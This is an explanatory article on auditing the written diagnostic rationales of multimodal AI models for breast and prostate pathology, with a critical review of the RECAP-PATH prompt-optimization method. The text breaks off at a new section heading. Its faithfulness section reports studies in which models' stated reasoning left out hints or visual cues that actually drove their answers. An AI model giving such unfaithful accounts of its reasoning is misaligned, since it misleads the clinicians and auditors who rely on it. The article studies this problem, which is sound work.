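# Auditing the written explanations of cancer pathology models

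## How pathologists diagnose cancer, how models write reasons, and four tests of an explanation

Histopathology, the study of diseased tissue under a microscope, is central to diagnosing cancer. A doctor takes a tissue sample, a laboratory slices and stains it, and a pathologist decides what it shows. Multimodal language models, which accept images and text and answer in text, can now attempt the pathologist's task. Given an image of stained tissue, such a model can name a diagnosis and write out the reasons for it, called its rationale. In an audit, a person or a program checks whether the diagnosis and the rationale are reliable.

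A model's rationale often reads like a pathologist's notes. Whether it can serve the same purpose depends on what pathologists look for in tissue and how the model generates the rationale.

### What a pathologist looks for

The standard stains for cancer diagnosis are hematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Hematoxylin colors cell nuclei purplish blue, and eosin colors the rest of the cell and the material between cells pink. A pathologist can therefore judge the layout of the tissue and the state of single nuclei from one H&E image. A digital scan of the entire slide, called a whole-slide image, often contains billions of pixels, so researchers commonly cut out a small region, called a patch, and give a model only that patch.

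Breast tissue is the running example. *A 3D in vitro model of the human breast duct* describes a normal milk duct as a central channel lined by a layer of luminal cells. Myoepithelial cells lie outside this layer and contract during lactation to push the milk along. A thin sheet called the basement membrane encloses both layers and separates the duct from the surrounding supporting tissue, the stroma.

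In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), malignant cells multiply inside the duct without leaving it. Bane (2013), in *Ductal Carcinoma In Situ*, defines the disease as one in which the cancer cells have not breached the myoepithelial layer. According to *DCIS Progression and the Tumor Microenvironment*, this confinement prevents the cells from spreading by keeping them away from blood vessels and lymphatic channels. In invasive carcinoma, the cells have crossed into the stroma. Pathologists call a crossing of 1 mm or less microinvasion, and even this often prompts a biopsy of the lymph nodes.

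To tell these conditions apart, a pathologist looks at the architecture, or how the cells are arranged. DCIS may fill a duct completely or leave round holes (the cribriform pattern), but it tends to keep the neat outline of a duct. Invasive cells more often form irregular glands, cords or small clusters in the stroma. The pathologist determines the grade from the nuclei. In Bane's account, low-grade nuclei look alike and measure 1.5 to 2 times the diameter of a red blood cell, while high-grade nuclei exceed 2.5 times that diameter, vary in shape and have irregular chromatin. Nuclei that fit neither description are intermediate grade. High-grade DCIS often has a core of dead cells and debris, known as comedo necrosis.

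Dividing cells, or mitoses, count most heavily once a tumor is invasive. *Grading of invasive breast carcinoma* (van Dooijeweert, van Diest and Ellis, 2021) describes the Nottingham system, which gives one to three points each for gland formation, nuclear appearance and mitotic count. A tumor earns one point if glands make up more than 75% of it, two if they make up 10 to 75%, and three if they make up less than 10%. The thresholds for mitoses depend on the microscope. With a field 0.50 mm across, up to 7 mitoses earn one point, 8 to 14 earn two, and 15 or more earn three. A total of 3 to 5 points is grade I, 6 or 7 is grade II, and 8 or 9 is grade III. For example, a tumor with glands in 5% of its area (three points), nuclei a little under twice normal size (two) and 14 mitoses (two) scores 7 and is grade II. One more mitosis would make it grade III, so a small counting error in a rationale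 can change the conclusion.

H&E does not always settle whether a carcinoma is invasive. Pervez and Khan (2007), in *Infiltrating ductal carcinoma breast with central necrosis*, describe invasive carcinomas that were first read as DCIS because they closely resembled high-grade DCIS with comedo necrosis. Stains for myoepithelial cells corrected the diagnosis. But the absence of those cells does not prove invasion. Quinn, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *World Health Organization classification of tumours of the breast 6th edition 2026*, report that lesions that look like DCIS but have no demonstrable myoepithelial cells remain an unresolved problem. The new edition advises against calling such a lesion invasive, even when stains show no basement membrane, unless it also has a recognizable invasive pattern. A rationale that treats a missing myoepithelial layer as proof of invasion would therefore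 follow Bane's definition exactly but go against current advice.

### How a model turns an image into reasons

PathChat, a 2024 assistant for pathologists, is now a historical system, but its makers published its design in unusual detail. *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes its three components. An image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers that summarize its visual features. The team took UNI, an encoder trained on more than 100 million tissue patches, and trained it further on 1.18 million images with captions. A projector condenses the encoder's output into 128 vectors and converts them to the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, receives these vectors and the user's question and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word)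 at a time.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the projector and the language model on 456,916 instructions with reference answers. They adjusted the model to increase the quantity

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(a_i \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}, q, v),$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th token of a reference answer of length $L$, $q$ is the instruction and $v$ is the image. In words, training makes each token of the reference answer more probable, given the image, the question and the tokens before it. The reference answers drew on image captions, journal articles and case reports, whose authors were writing about tissue. Nothing in the formula compares the words of an answer with the computation inside PathChat that led to the diagnosis. The rationale is further output of that computation, generated in the same way as the diagnosis, and not a readout of it.

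If a model states its diagnosis before explaining it, the explanation cannot have produced the diagnosis. If the explanation comes first, it can influence the diagnosis, but the model can still use the image vectors and the question at every step, and these can determine the answer independently of the written reasons. Later reasoning models write much more before they answer, but the extra length doesn't guarantee that the written reasons determine the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

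On 105 multiple-choice questions, PathChat chose the right diagnosis 78.1% of the time from the image alone and 89.5% when it also received details such as the patient's age, sex, history and radiology findings, a net gain of twelve questions. In those cases the clinical details presumably changed the answer, so a rationale that covered only nuclei and glands would have left out a decisive factor. Seven pathologists also ranked PathChat's free-text answers against those of other models for relevance, correctness and the quality of any explanation. They preferred PathChat's answers to those of GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on a median of 56.5% of questions. These rankings measure how good an answer looks to an expert, but they cannot show how the model reached it.

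Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024) examined the explanations themselves in *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*. Without example images, GPT-4V told tumor from normal colon tissue only 61.7% of the time, little better than guessing. When the team mapped its explanations by similarity of meaning, they grouped clearly by GPT-4V's answer and only poorly by the true label. This is weak evidence about what caused the answers, since any texts arguing for "tumor" will share vocabulary. But it shows that a model can write a suitable explanation for whichever answer it gives. Adding example images to the prompt raised accuracy, to 90% with ten of each kind, and the explanations matched the true labels more closely.

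### Plausible and faithful explanations

These results are easier to sort out with a distinction from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, in which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating two properties of explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. A system that learns to write explanations from human examples will tend to write plausible ones, but they may not be faithful. PathChat closely fits that description. Jacovi and Goldberg see a danger in plausible but unfaithful explanations. They imagine a judge who reads a persuasive account of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the program's actual reasoning.

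Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusions apply directly to pathology. First, human judgment cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A panel of pathologists that approves a rationale has therefore shown only that it is plausible, and perhaps that it is good pathology. Second, faithfulness should not be measured by whether the model's answers are correct, since a faithful explanation of a mistake should reveal mistaken reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also expected that no explanation would ever be perfectly faithful, so they asked for measures of degree rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

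### Four questions for an auditor

The question "Is this a good explanation?" is too vague to audit. It combines four separate questions, and a rationale can do well on any one of them and badly on the other three.

One test is whether each statement is grounded, meaning true of the image the model was given. Anyone competent to read the image can check this sentence by sentence, for example by looking at whether the nuclei are large or the duct contains necrosis. The test applies only to statements about what is visible. A remark that high-grade DCIS recurs more often may be correct, but no image can confirm it. A correct diagnosis also doesn't show that the statements leading up to it are grounded. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) found that general multimodal models sometimes reached correct answers through ungrounded steps and wrong answers after accurate descriptions. *On the Faithfulness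 of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) corrupted the visual information in models' reasoning and found that accuracy hardly changed. Much of the literature calls groundedness "visual faithfulness", an unfortunate term because a statement can be true of an image without having contributed to the answer.

Expert agreement is how closely a rationale's criteria and findings match those a pathologist would give. A rationale can be accurate but leave out the observations that matter most. When distinguishing DCIS from invasive carcinoma, for example, the edge of the duct and the stroma beyond it matter more than the size of the nuclei. Pathologists also differ among themselves, and their criteria change over time. The previous WHO classification normally required five features for a diagnosis of malignant phyllodes tumor (a rare breast tumor), while the 2026 edition accepts four of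 the five. Lu and colleagues warned that a model trained on past texts may reproduce a past consensus.

A rationale is causally faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Testers can't establish this by reading the rationale; they have to change something and watch the output. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Explainable to Explained AI* with a program that scores colorectal cancer tissue for risk. According to an explanation based on earlier analyses, organized infiltration by immune cells lowered the score. When the team shifted the image patch slightly to take in more immune cells, the score rose. Elsewhere on the slides such cells did go with low scores, so the explanation was partly right, and only the experiment could show where it failed. For a language model, testers can alter the image or the prompt, or edit the rationale itself, as *Position, Not Provenance*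 (2026) does with medical models. All such tests are proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that they rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and that measuring faithfulness remains an open problem.

Evidence that a model's stated reasoning can omit what drove its answer came first from text-only models. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues in 2023 planted biasing features in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted toward the suggestion, but their reasoning did not mention it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% on three sets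 of school science questions, which suggests that the science answers were mostly fixed before the reasoning was written. Young reports that in 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had changed its answers in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young's own tests of 12 open-weight reasoning models found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. When they drew 16 explanations per question from one small model, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's suggestion rose to nearly 90%. Repeated sampling did little for hints hidden in formatting or metadata, so their objection holds for some cues but does not explain why the least conspicuous ones go unmentioned.

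Models are more likely to leave an influence out of their explanations when it comes from an image. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that multimodal models mentioned visual cues less often than written ones, even when the models were specialized for reasoning. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 50 questions about the colors of polygons that it had answered correctly without cues. When marks in the image pointed to a wrong color, the model chose that color 44 times and didn't mention the marks in 40 of those cases. When a written hint was added, it chose the wrong color 49 times. Only 6 of those 49 explanations mentioned neither cue, but 35 mentioned only the written hint. The model therefore disclosed more while making more errors, and it usually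 still left out the visual cue. The result varied across the four models tested, and polygons are very different from tissue, but a pattern like this could badly mislead an auditor who counts acknowledged influences.

The remaining test is whether the rationale supports error detection, meaning that a reader can use it to tell wrong diagnoses from right ones. The auditor needs a collection of cases, including some the model got wrong, and has to check whether the explanations for right and wrong diagnoses differ. Jacovi and Goldberg show that error detection is separate from faithfulness by inventing a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users quickly learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresents what the system did.

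### One patch, four rationales

In a hypothetical case, an H&E patch shows a single swollen duct. Its nuclei are irregular and about three times the width of a red blood cell, dead cells fill its center, and a thin, unbroken rim of myoepithelial cells follows its smooth outline. The stroma contains no tumor cells. The correct diagnosis is high-grade DCIS. Four invented models receive the patch and a request form marked "suspected DCIS", and all four answer correctly. Each has also diagnosed several hundred other patches, so a tester knows how its rationales read when it is wrong.

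One model writes: "Large, irregular nuclei inside an intact myoepithelial rim; nine cells are dividing." This rationale lacks grounding because one of its statements is false. Only two of the nine cells are dividing, and the other seven are dying. Pathologists who looked at the patch made the same miscount, so the rationale has expert agreement. Only a stain for phosphohistone H3, a protein abundant in dividing cells, revealed the error. The rationale is also causally faithful, because the model's answer changes when the tester masks the seven dying cells, the nuclei of the other cells or the rim. When this model gets a patch wrong, its rationale usually doesn't mention a rim, so readers can treat that omission as a warning.

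The second model writes, "The duct stains deep purple against pale pink surroundings, with a sharp change of color at its edge." This rationale describes the image accurately. When the tester recolors the patch, the model's answer changes with the contrast, as the rationale implies, and when the model is wrong, its rationale nearly always describes the contrast as weak. The rationale fails the test of expert agreement because no pathologist would diagnose DCIS from the strength of the stain. It would still be useful to an auditor because it reveals that the model uses a bad criterion.

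The third model writes a textbook description, "High-grade nuclei and comedo necrosis, confined by a smooth outline and an intact myoepithelial layer." When the tester changes the request form to "suspected invasive carcinoma", the model changes its diagnosis to invasive carcinoma but describes the duct as before. Changing the nuclei or the outline changes the description but not the diagnosis. The diagnosis therefore came from the form, and because the rationale never mentions the form, it is not causally faithful. It still supports error detection, because the description contradicts the diagnosis whenever the form is wrong. Balasubramanian and colleagues saw something similar in real models, whose reasoning sometimes pointed to the right answer just before they gave a different one, and suggested treating such mismatches as a warning sign.

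The last model's rationale is "A smoothly rounded nest of cells with high-grade nuclei and central necrosis, consistent with high-grade DCIS." The statements are true, pathologists use these criteria, and the diagnosis changes when the tester alters the features named in the rationale. Then the tester supplies invasive tumors like those of Pervez and Khan. The model gives the same diagnosis, which is now wrong, and the same reasons, which are still true of the image. A reader cannot tell the wrong diagnoses from the right one by the rationales alone and would need the myoepithelial stain.

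## RECAP-PATH: a model that writes its own diagnostic criteria

The four invented models developed their own criteria, good or bad. A developer can instead tell a model which features to look for, but the wording of that instruction can change many diagnoses. In *Adaptive diagnostic reasoning framework for pathology with multimodal large language models*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) had the model write the instruction itself. Their system, RECAP-PATH, starts with a vague prompt to describe a tissue image. It then repeatedly revises the prompt, using the cases the model got wrong, until the prompt becomes a list of diagnostic criteria. The model itself is not retrained.

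The team calls the rationales "audit-ready". That label fits RECAP-PATH better than it fits a system that generates an explanation after the diagnosis, because RECAP-PATH writes the rationale first and uses it as an input to the diagnosis. Whether the label is accurate depends on what the learning process rewards and how much the diagnosis depends on the written text.

### Two calls to the same model

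In the usual arrangement, a user gives the model an image $x$ and a classification prompt $p$, such as a request to choose between "normal" and "invasive carcinoma". The model returns a predicted label, $\hat{y} = \text{MLLM}(x, p)$, where MLLM stands for the multimodal language model. RECAP-PATH replaces this single call with two:

$$s = \text{MLLM}(x, q), \qquad \hat{y} = \text{MLLM}(x, [p, s]).$$

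In the first call, the model follows the description prompt $q$ to write a description $s$ of the image. In the second, it receives the image again, along with $s$ and the classification prompt, and chooses a label. The description serves as the rationale. It should name the visible features and explain what each one means for the diagnosis.

Hong and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to 0.7 for descriptions and 0 for labels. The model can therefore write a somewhat different rationale each time it is given the same image, so a saved rationale is one of several that an auditor might have seen. Given the same image and rationale, the model should always produce the same label.

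The two-call design comes from AutoSEP, a system that some of the same researchers had built to tell apart similar birds, butterflies, dogs and plants. Hong, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlabeled Data Improves Fine-Grained Image Zero-shot Classification with Multimodal LLMs* that describing an image first can lower accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, distinguished dandelion, shepherd's purse and prickly lettuce 86% of the time when it answered directly, but 77% of the time when it first wrote a description from a simple hand-written prompt. The description prompt has to be improved before it helps, and most of RECAP-PATH is a procedure for improving it automatically.

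### How the prompt improves

Each round of learning starts from a small set of images with known diagnoses. The model describes and classifies each image, and the program collects the ones it got wrong. The program draws four samples from these errors. For each sample, the model generates an explanation of why the prompt may have led to the mistakes (Reflect) and rewrites the prompt to fix the fault (Modify). The program scores the old and new prompts together, and the best go on to the next round. The number of prompts kept is four in the methods section but three in the results section. If it is four, a full round compares 20 prompts, 16 of them new.

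Suppose the first prompt requests only distinguishing characteristics. The model describes an invasive tumor as "crowded, dark, irregular nuclei in rounded groups" and mislabels it as DCIS. When the model reviews this error, its output might identify the location of those groups as a missing criterion. The revised prompt would then include whether the tumor cells stay inside a duct or have entered the stroma.

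The rule for choosing the best prompts changes halfway through. In the first phase, which Hong and colleagues call diversification, the program rewards medical vocabulary. Let $T(q_i)$ be the number of biomedical terms in prompt $q_i$, and $U(q_i)$ the number of those terms that appear in no other prompt. The program divides each count by the highest count that any prompt achieved and adds the results:

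$$D(q_i) = \frac{T(q_i)}{\max_j T(q_j)} + \frac{U(q_i)}{\max_j U(q_j)}.$$

If the prompts in a pool have at most 20 medical terms and at most 6 unique ones, a prompt with 12 medical terms, 3 of them unique, scores 12/20 + 3/6 = 1.1 out of a possible 2. A prompt with 20 medical terms but no unique ones scores 1.0 and ranks lower. The formula doesn't use images or diagnoses, so an irrelevant medical term counts as much as "stromal invasion".

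In the second phase the program scores each prompt by the share of training images that the model classifies correctly:

$$S(q) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images, $y_i$ is the true label of image $i$, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. With 60 training images and 6 errors, the score is 0.9. A single image shifts the score by 1.7 percentage points, so chance will sometimes determine which of two good prompts scores higher.

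Accuracy fell slightly during the first phase, then rose quickly in the second and leveled off after about six rounds. The vocabulary score rose in the first phase and fell slightly in the second, but the final prompts were still more than twice as diverse as prompts produced without the first phase.

AutoSEP had scored a prompt by testing whether the model could match the resulting descriptions to images. The model was given an image with two descriptions, one written for that image and one for another, and had to pick the right one. This check is weak, because a model that misperceives an image when describing it may misperceive it in the same way when choosing between descriptions, but it does compare the description with the image. This difference matters for auditing because RECAP-PATH's two scores count the terms in the prompt and the correct final labels, and neither checks whether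 the description in between is grounded.

### What the optimized prompts achieved

The main experiments used BRACS, a public collection of 4,539 H&E regions cut from 387 whole-slide images of 151 patients. For each diagnosis, Hong and colleagues used 30 images for learning and about 80 for testing. They ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google released in February 2025, and a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both are far behind the models of late 2026, so the figures below are better evidence about the method than about what current models can do.

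| Task on BRACS | Model | First prompt | Optimized prompt | Hand-written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or invasive | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9% | 91.3% | 86.0% |
| Normal or invasive | GPT-4o | 52.3% | 80.3% | – |
| DCIS or invasive | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.5% | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| DCIS or invasive | GPT-4o | 59.5% | 89.5% | – |
| Normal, DCIS or invasive | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.3% | 77.8% | 60.5% |
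| Normal, DCIS or invasive | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 63.8% | – |

The gains over the first prompt are large in every row. The comparisons with other methods are much closer. Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of CLIP, an older model that turns an image into a list of numbers. The classifier computes a weighted sum of those numbers and writes no text. It told normal tissue from invasive carcinoma 92.5% of the time, though the methods section describes using CLIP without any training, so the setup is uncertain. Automatic Prompt Engineer, an earlier method that searches for good prompts without the description step, reached 88.0%.

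On about 160 test images, the CLIP classifier beat RECAP-PATH by two images, and RECAP-PATH beat the earlier prompt search by about five. RECAP-PATH's published 95% interval, 90.3% to 92.2%, looks narrow because it includes only the variation between generated prompts. The choice of test images adds an uncertainty of roughly four points in either direction. RECAP-PATH therefore roughly matched a classifier that gives no reasons, which is a respectable result for a method that also produces readable text. But since that classifier reached similar accuracy without written reasons, RECAP-PATH's accuracy is not evidence that its diagnoses depended on the text.

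Some of the improvement also came from correcting a bias. Without a description, Gemini strongly favored the answer "invasive carcinoma". On a test with equal numbers of both diagnoses, a model that always gives that answer scores 50%, and any instruction that makes it more cautious will raise its accuracy, even if it detects nothing new in the tissue. By the end of the optimization, the errors were split about evenly between the two diagnoses. Hong and colleagues interpret this as a move toward "evidence-based decisions", but a shifted threshold would produce much the same figures.

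In the DCIS task, Gemini recognized 85% of the DCIS images and 90% of the invasive ones, so it mistook about one invasive image in ten for DCIS. When normal tissue was added as an option, most errors were normal images labeled as DCIS. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model was relying on whether cells were confined to ducts, which is true of both normal tissue and DCIS. If so, a rationale based on all the cells lying inside a duct could be accurate and still support the wrong diagnosis.

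The method also worked on two other datasets, though the team had to optimize it anew for each. BACH is a set of breast images with about half the resolution of BRACS. The team used 120 of its images for learning and 80 for testing, and separated normal tissue from invasive carcinoma about as accurately as on BRACS. SICAPv2 contains 18,783 prostate patches from 155 patients, labeled with the standard Gleason grades for prostate cancer. The team merged the grades into a single category, "cancer", used 200 patches for learning and 1,286 for testing, and reported high and balanced accuracy. They drew the learning and test patches at random from the same pool, so some patients almost certainly contributed to both. This overlap matters less than it would for a trained network, because a page of text can't hold the details of many patches.

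Qwen2.5-VL-72B is an open model, so a hospital could run it on its own computers without sending images to a company. Its accuracy in distinguishing normal from invasive tissue rose from 55.5% to 67.0%, but it still got about one image in three wrong.

### Where the criteria come from

The optimized prompt for BRACS covers invasion, tissue architecture, nuclei, stroma and mitoses, close to the list a pathologist would give. The prompt for telling DCIS from invasive carcinoma covers the features that matter most for that distinction: whether malignant cells stay within ducts, whether they have entered the stroma, and how they grow. The prostate prompt describes the shape and arrangement of glands. Nobody had supplied these lists. Hong and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that the system "automatically learns the specific criteria for diagnosing cancer on its own" from tissue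 images.

Gemini can't have learned its criteria from the labeled images alone. Sixty labels, each a choice between two diagnoses, carry at most 60 bits of information, which is far too little to learn pathology from scratch. The criteria were probably already in Gemini's training texts, and the labels helped select which of them went into the prompt. Pathologists wrote those texts, directly or indirectly, so the expert agreement, though real, isn't an independent rediscovery of what pathologists know.

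The team also tested hand-written clinical definitions, which reached only 86.0% on normal against invasive tissue. The definitions made no difference on the three-way task, and on DCIS against invasive carcinoma Gemini scored three points lower with them than with its first, vague prompt. Hong and colleagues conclude that general medical knowledge has to be adapted to the particular model. A single set of definitions is weak evidence, since another person's list might have done better. Still, a good hand-written list should do as well as the optimized criteria if only their content matters. The result therefore fits the idea that optimization finds sound criteria and also wording, emphasis and thresholds that suit one model.

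An experiment with swapped prompts helps to separate the two. When Gemini used prompts developed by GPT-4o, it scored 86.8% on normal against invasive tissue, compared with 71.9% for its first prompt and 91.3% for its own optimized one. It kept about three quarters of the gain. GPT-4o scored 71.0% with Gemini's prompts, compared with 52.3% for its first prompt and 80.3% for its own optimized one, and kept about two thirds of the gain. Hong and colleagues say this confirms that the prompts capture "transferable morphological principles rather than model-specific artifacts". Most of the benefit does seem to carry over, but a quarter to a third of it seems to depend on the pairing of prompt and model.

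The limitations listed by the team support the same conclusion. The team warns that a prompt tuned on one breast cancer dataset may not work well on another, and that each new dataset requires its own optimization. General principles of breast pathology should not need rewriting for a different collection of images. Some of what the prompt picks up is presumably specific to the images, such as their resolution, how much tissue they show, or where the people who labeled them set the boundaries between classes.

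Results from other medical tasks show how much a prompt can raise a score without improving anyone's criteria. *Prompt Triage* (Singhvi, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) tested four automatic prompt optimizers on ten open models and five tasks in radiology, gastroenterology and dermatology. The best optimized prompt beat the original in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and task, with a median relative gain of 53%. Some of the largest gains look odd. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, scored 0% at labeling skin tone with the original prompt and 83% with the best optimized one. Guessing from a list of options would have gotten some of the 104 images right, so the zero suggests that the model was giving its answers in a form the scoring program didn't accept. Optimizers favor any prompt change that raises the score, including one that only fixes the answer format.

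The approach may still help as models improve. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) reports that GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o, was among those that gained most from optimized prompts when looking for mistakes in medical notes. That task involves no images, and GPT-5 is no longer current, so it is unclear whether today's best models would gain as much on tissue images.

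### Nine evaluations by three pathologists

Accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the descriptions, so Hong and colleagues asked three board-certified pathologists to assess them. The pathologists saw images of normal tissue and invasive carcinoma with descriptions from different stages of the optimization. Without knowing how each description was produced, they judged its accuracy, completeness and clarity and commented on its diagnostic relevance. The team then fed these comments back into the process and instructed the model to follow the principles behind them. In a second blinded comparison, pathologists rated descriptions written with this expert knowledge nearly 20% higher for clinical coherence than those written without it, a statistically significant difference.

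The comparison rests on nine evaluations, three from each of three pathologists. The team tested the difference with Student's t-test and treated the nine as independent, but one person's ratings are likely to be similar, because a generous or strict pathologist would shift all three. The effective sample size is therefore somewhere between three and the nine that the test assumes.

A more serious problem is that the pathologists whose feedback shaped the prompts also judged the result. They didn't know which descriptions had used the feedback, but they could still favor the ones that contained what they had asked for. A pathologist who complains that the descriptions neglect nucleoli (small dark bodies inside the nucleus) will naturally prefer a later version that mentions them. The survey therefore shows that the model can use feedback, but not whether its descriptions meet the standards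 of pathologists in general. Testing that would have required raters who had given no feedback, and ideally some descriptions by human pathologists in the same blinded set.

The ratings also combine several properties. Accuracy concerns grounding, completeness is closer to expert agreement, and clarity mostly makes a description more plausible, so a single coherence rating can rise because of any of the three. As Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, readers' ratings cannot establish that a rationale is causally faithful.

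Hong and colleagues say the pathologists' assessments directly informed later revisions of the prompt, but they also stress that the criteria emerged without explicit supervision, and their published algorithm has no step involving an expert. A hospital that wanted descriptions like the higher-rated ones would need pathologists as well as labeled images.

### Whether the rationales are ready for an audit

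The best argument for RECAP-PATH is that it gives pathologists findings they can check, whereas a label alone only lets them agree or disagree. If a description reports tumor cells in the stroma, a pathologist can look there and confirm or reject the finding. A heat map, the more traditional kind of explanation, highlights a region without naming what is wrong there. Written findings can also be kept on file for a tumor board, the group of specialists who decide on a patient's treatment. Hong and colleagues add that optimizing for accuracy alone may produce brief shortcuts, and they designed the first phase to prevent this.

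Another advantage, which the article discusses less, is that the criteria are a page of plain English. A pathologist can read them before the system diagnoses any patients, remove a bad criterion and see how the accuracy changes. Nobody can do that with the weights of the CLIP classifier. All of these benefits remain even if the rationale is not causally faithful, because the pathologist would use it as a checklist for examining the tissue.

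However, a checklist is useful only if its entries are true, and RECAP-PATH doesn't select for that. Its first phase favors prompts full of medical terms, which produce technical descriptions that sound competent whether or not they are correct. A prompt about mitoses will produce a remark about mitoses for every image, including those in which dying cells are easy to mistake for dividing ones. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent features, and say that anchoring the descriptions to valid criteria reduces the risk. But the model may still report "frequent mitoses", a valid reason to suspect a high-grade tumor, in a patch that doesn't have them.

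A prostate case in the article shows how unchecked detail can enter a rationale. The model described a tumor that pathologists had graded Gleason 4 + 4, and named cribriform architecture, infiltrating glands and nuclei of varying shape. Hong and colleagues present all three as consistent with expert criteria. But they also say that the dataset's grades depend on how glands and cells are arranged, so the nuclei may support a diagnosis of cancer but do not justify the grade. The test scored only whether the model correctly answered "cancer" or "non-cancer", so a wrong grade in the description would not have lowered its score.

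Another experiment suggests that the extra detail contributes little to the diagnosis. When the team skipped the vocabulary phase and optimized for accuracy alone, the model diagnosed about as well, but its descriptions were less structured and had less depth. Hong and colleagues could fairly reply that the detail is there to give the reader more to check. But readers will naturally take the additional findings as reasons for the diagnosis, even though the model can apparently diagnose about as well without them.

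Causal faithfulness is more directly in question in the second call, because the model still sees the image and can classify it without using the description. If the second call received only the text, the image could affect the label only through the description. Hong and colleagues supplied both the image and the description, presumably because a description always leaves something out.

The results show that the model doesn't always ignore the description. As the method is described, the image, the model and the classification prompt stay the same when the optimized description prompt replaces the first one, so the new prompt can affect the label only through the description. Gemini's accuracy at telling normal from invasive tissue rose by 19 points with the new prompt, so at least 31 or so of the 160 labels must have changed because the description changed. Similarly, in AutoSEP, a poor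 description made Gemini worse at recognizing plants than it was with the image alone. The labels for the other 129 or so pathology images may or may not have depended on the content of the descriptions.

Aubreville, Donovan and Bertram (2026) give another reason to think that text can outweigh the image in *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation*. They had AI agents examine whole-slide images through a web-based viewer. The best agent diagnosed 28.6% of cases correctly when given the slide, the organ and the species of the animal. The best result with a written description of the tissue was 68.6%. Finding a tumor on an entire slide is much harder than classifying a patch, so the gap would probably be smaller for RECAP-PATH. But these models were clearly better at reasoning from a pathologist's vocabulary than at reading the tissue.

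Even if a label depends closely on the description, it may not be based on the findings listed there. RECAP-PATH asks the model to explain the diagnostic significance of each feature, so a description may well end with a phrase like "consistent with invasive carcinoma". In the second call, the model could copy that verdict and ignore everything before it. The model would then have made its decision while writing the description, and the listed features might be the reasons for the verdict or might have been chosen to fit it.

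Hong and colleagues claim that interpretability emerges from the optimization, and they offer a map of the descriptions as evidence. They converted each description into 768 numbers that represent its meaning and plotted the results in two dimensions. Descriptions of normal and invasive tissue overlapped under the first prompt but formed two separate groups under the optimized one. Ferber and colleagues had already found that GPT-4V's explanations group by the answer they support, even when that answer is often wrong. With accuracy above 90%, grouping by answer looks nearly identical to grouping by true diagnosis, so the map can't show whether the descriptions capture the tissue or only restate the model's answer in suitable language.

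No experiment in the main article removes or alters the description while holding everything else fixed. Hong and colleagues cite their supplementary figures there for other purposes, such as sample prompts, the survey questionnaire and misclassified images. The closest experiment is a comparison across three stages. With no description, Gemini leaned heavily toward invasive carcinoma. A description from the first prompt reduced this bias slightly, and full optimization removed most of it. This confirms that descriptions can shift the overall pattern of answers, but not that any particular finding in a description affects the answer. The pipeline is unusually well suited to a sharper test because the description is separate text. A tester could change "infiltrating" to "confined", leave the image alone and see whether the label changes.

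Hong and colleagues made more careful claims about RECAP-PATH in the published article than in the preprint. The preprint of November 2025 presented it as "an interpretable framework" and called practical auditability its principal advance. The article of March 2026 describes it as a framework to facilitate clinical verification, and states that it puts practical auditability ahead of "intrinsic model interpretability". The article also adds a caveat that experts should use the rationales to check diagnoses and study errors, but should not take them for "an infallible window" into how the model decides. The caveat fairly describes what the evidence supports, but it fits poorly with a sentence kept from the preprint, which says that the descriptions "explicitly articulate the visual features underlying each diagnostic decision".

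The main article doesn't test whether readers could use the rationales to detect errors. Hong and colleagues reviewed the misclassified images and traced most errors to a narrow field of view or to image flaws that hid important features. But they already knew these cases were wrong, which a pathologist using the system on a new patient would not know.

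## An expert rates explanations of right and wrong answers

In *Illusion of competence*, Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues (2026) compared the rationales for right and wrong answers in cytology, the study of single cells. A cytologist judges a cell's size, its nucleus and the granules in its cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus), but has no ducts or stroma to look at.

### A model trained only on cell names

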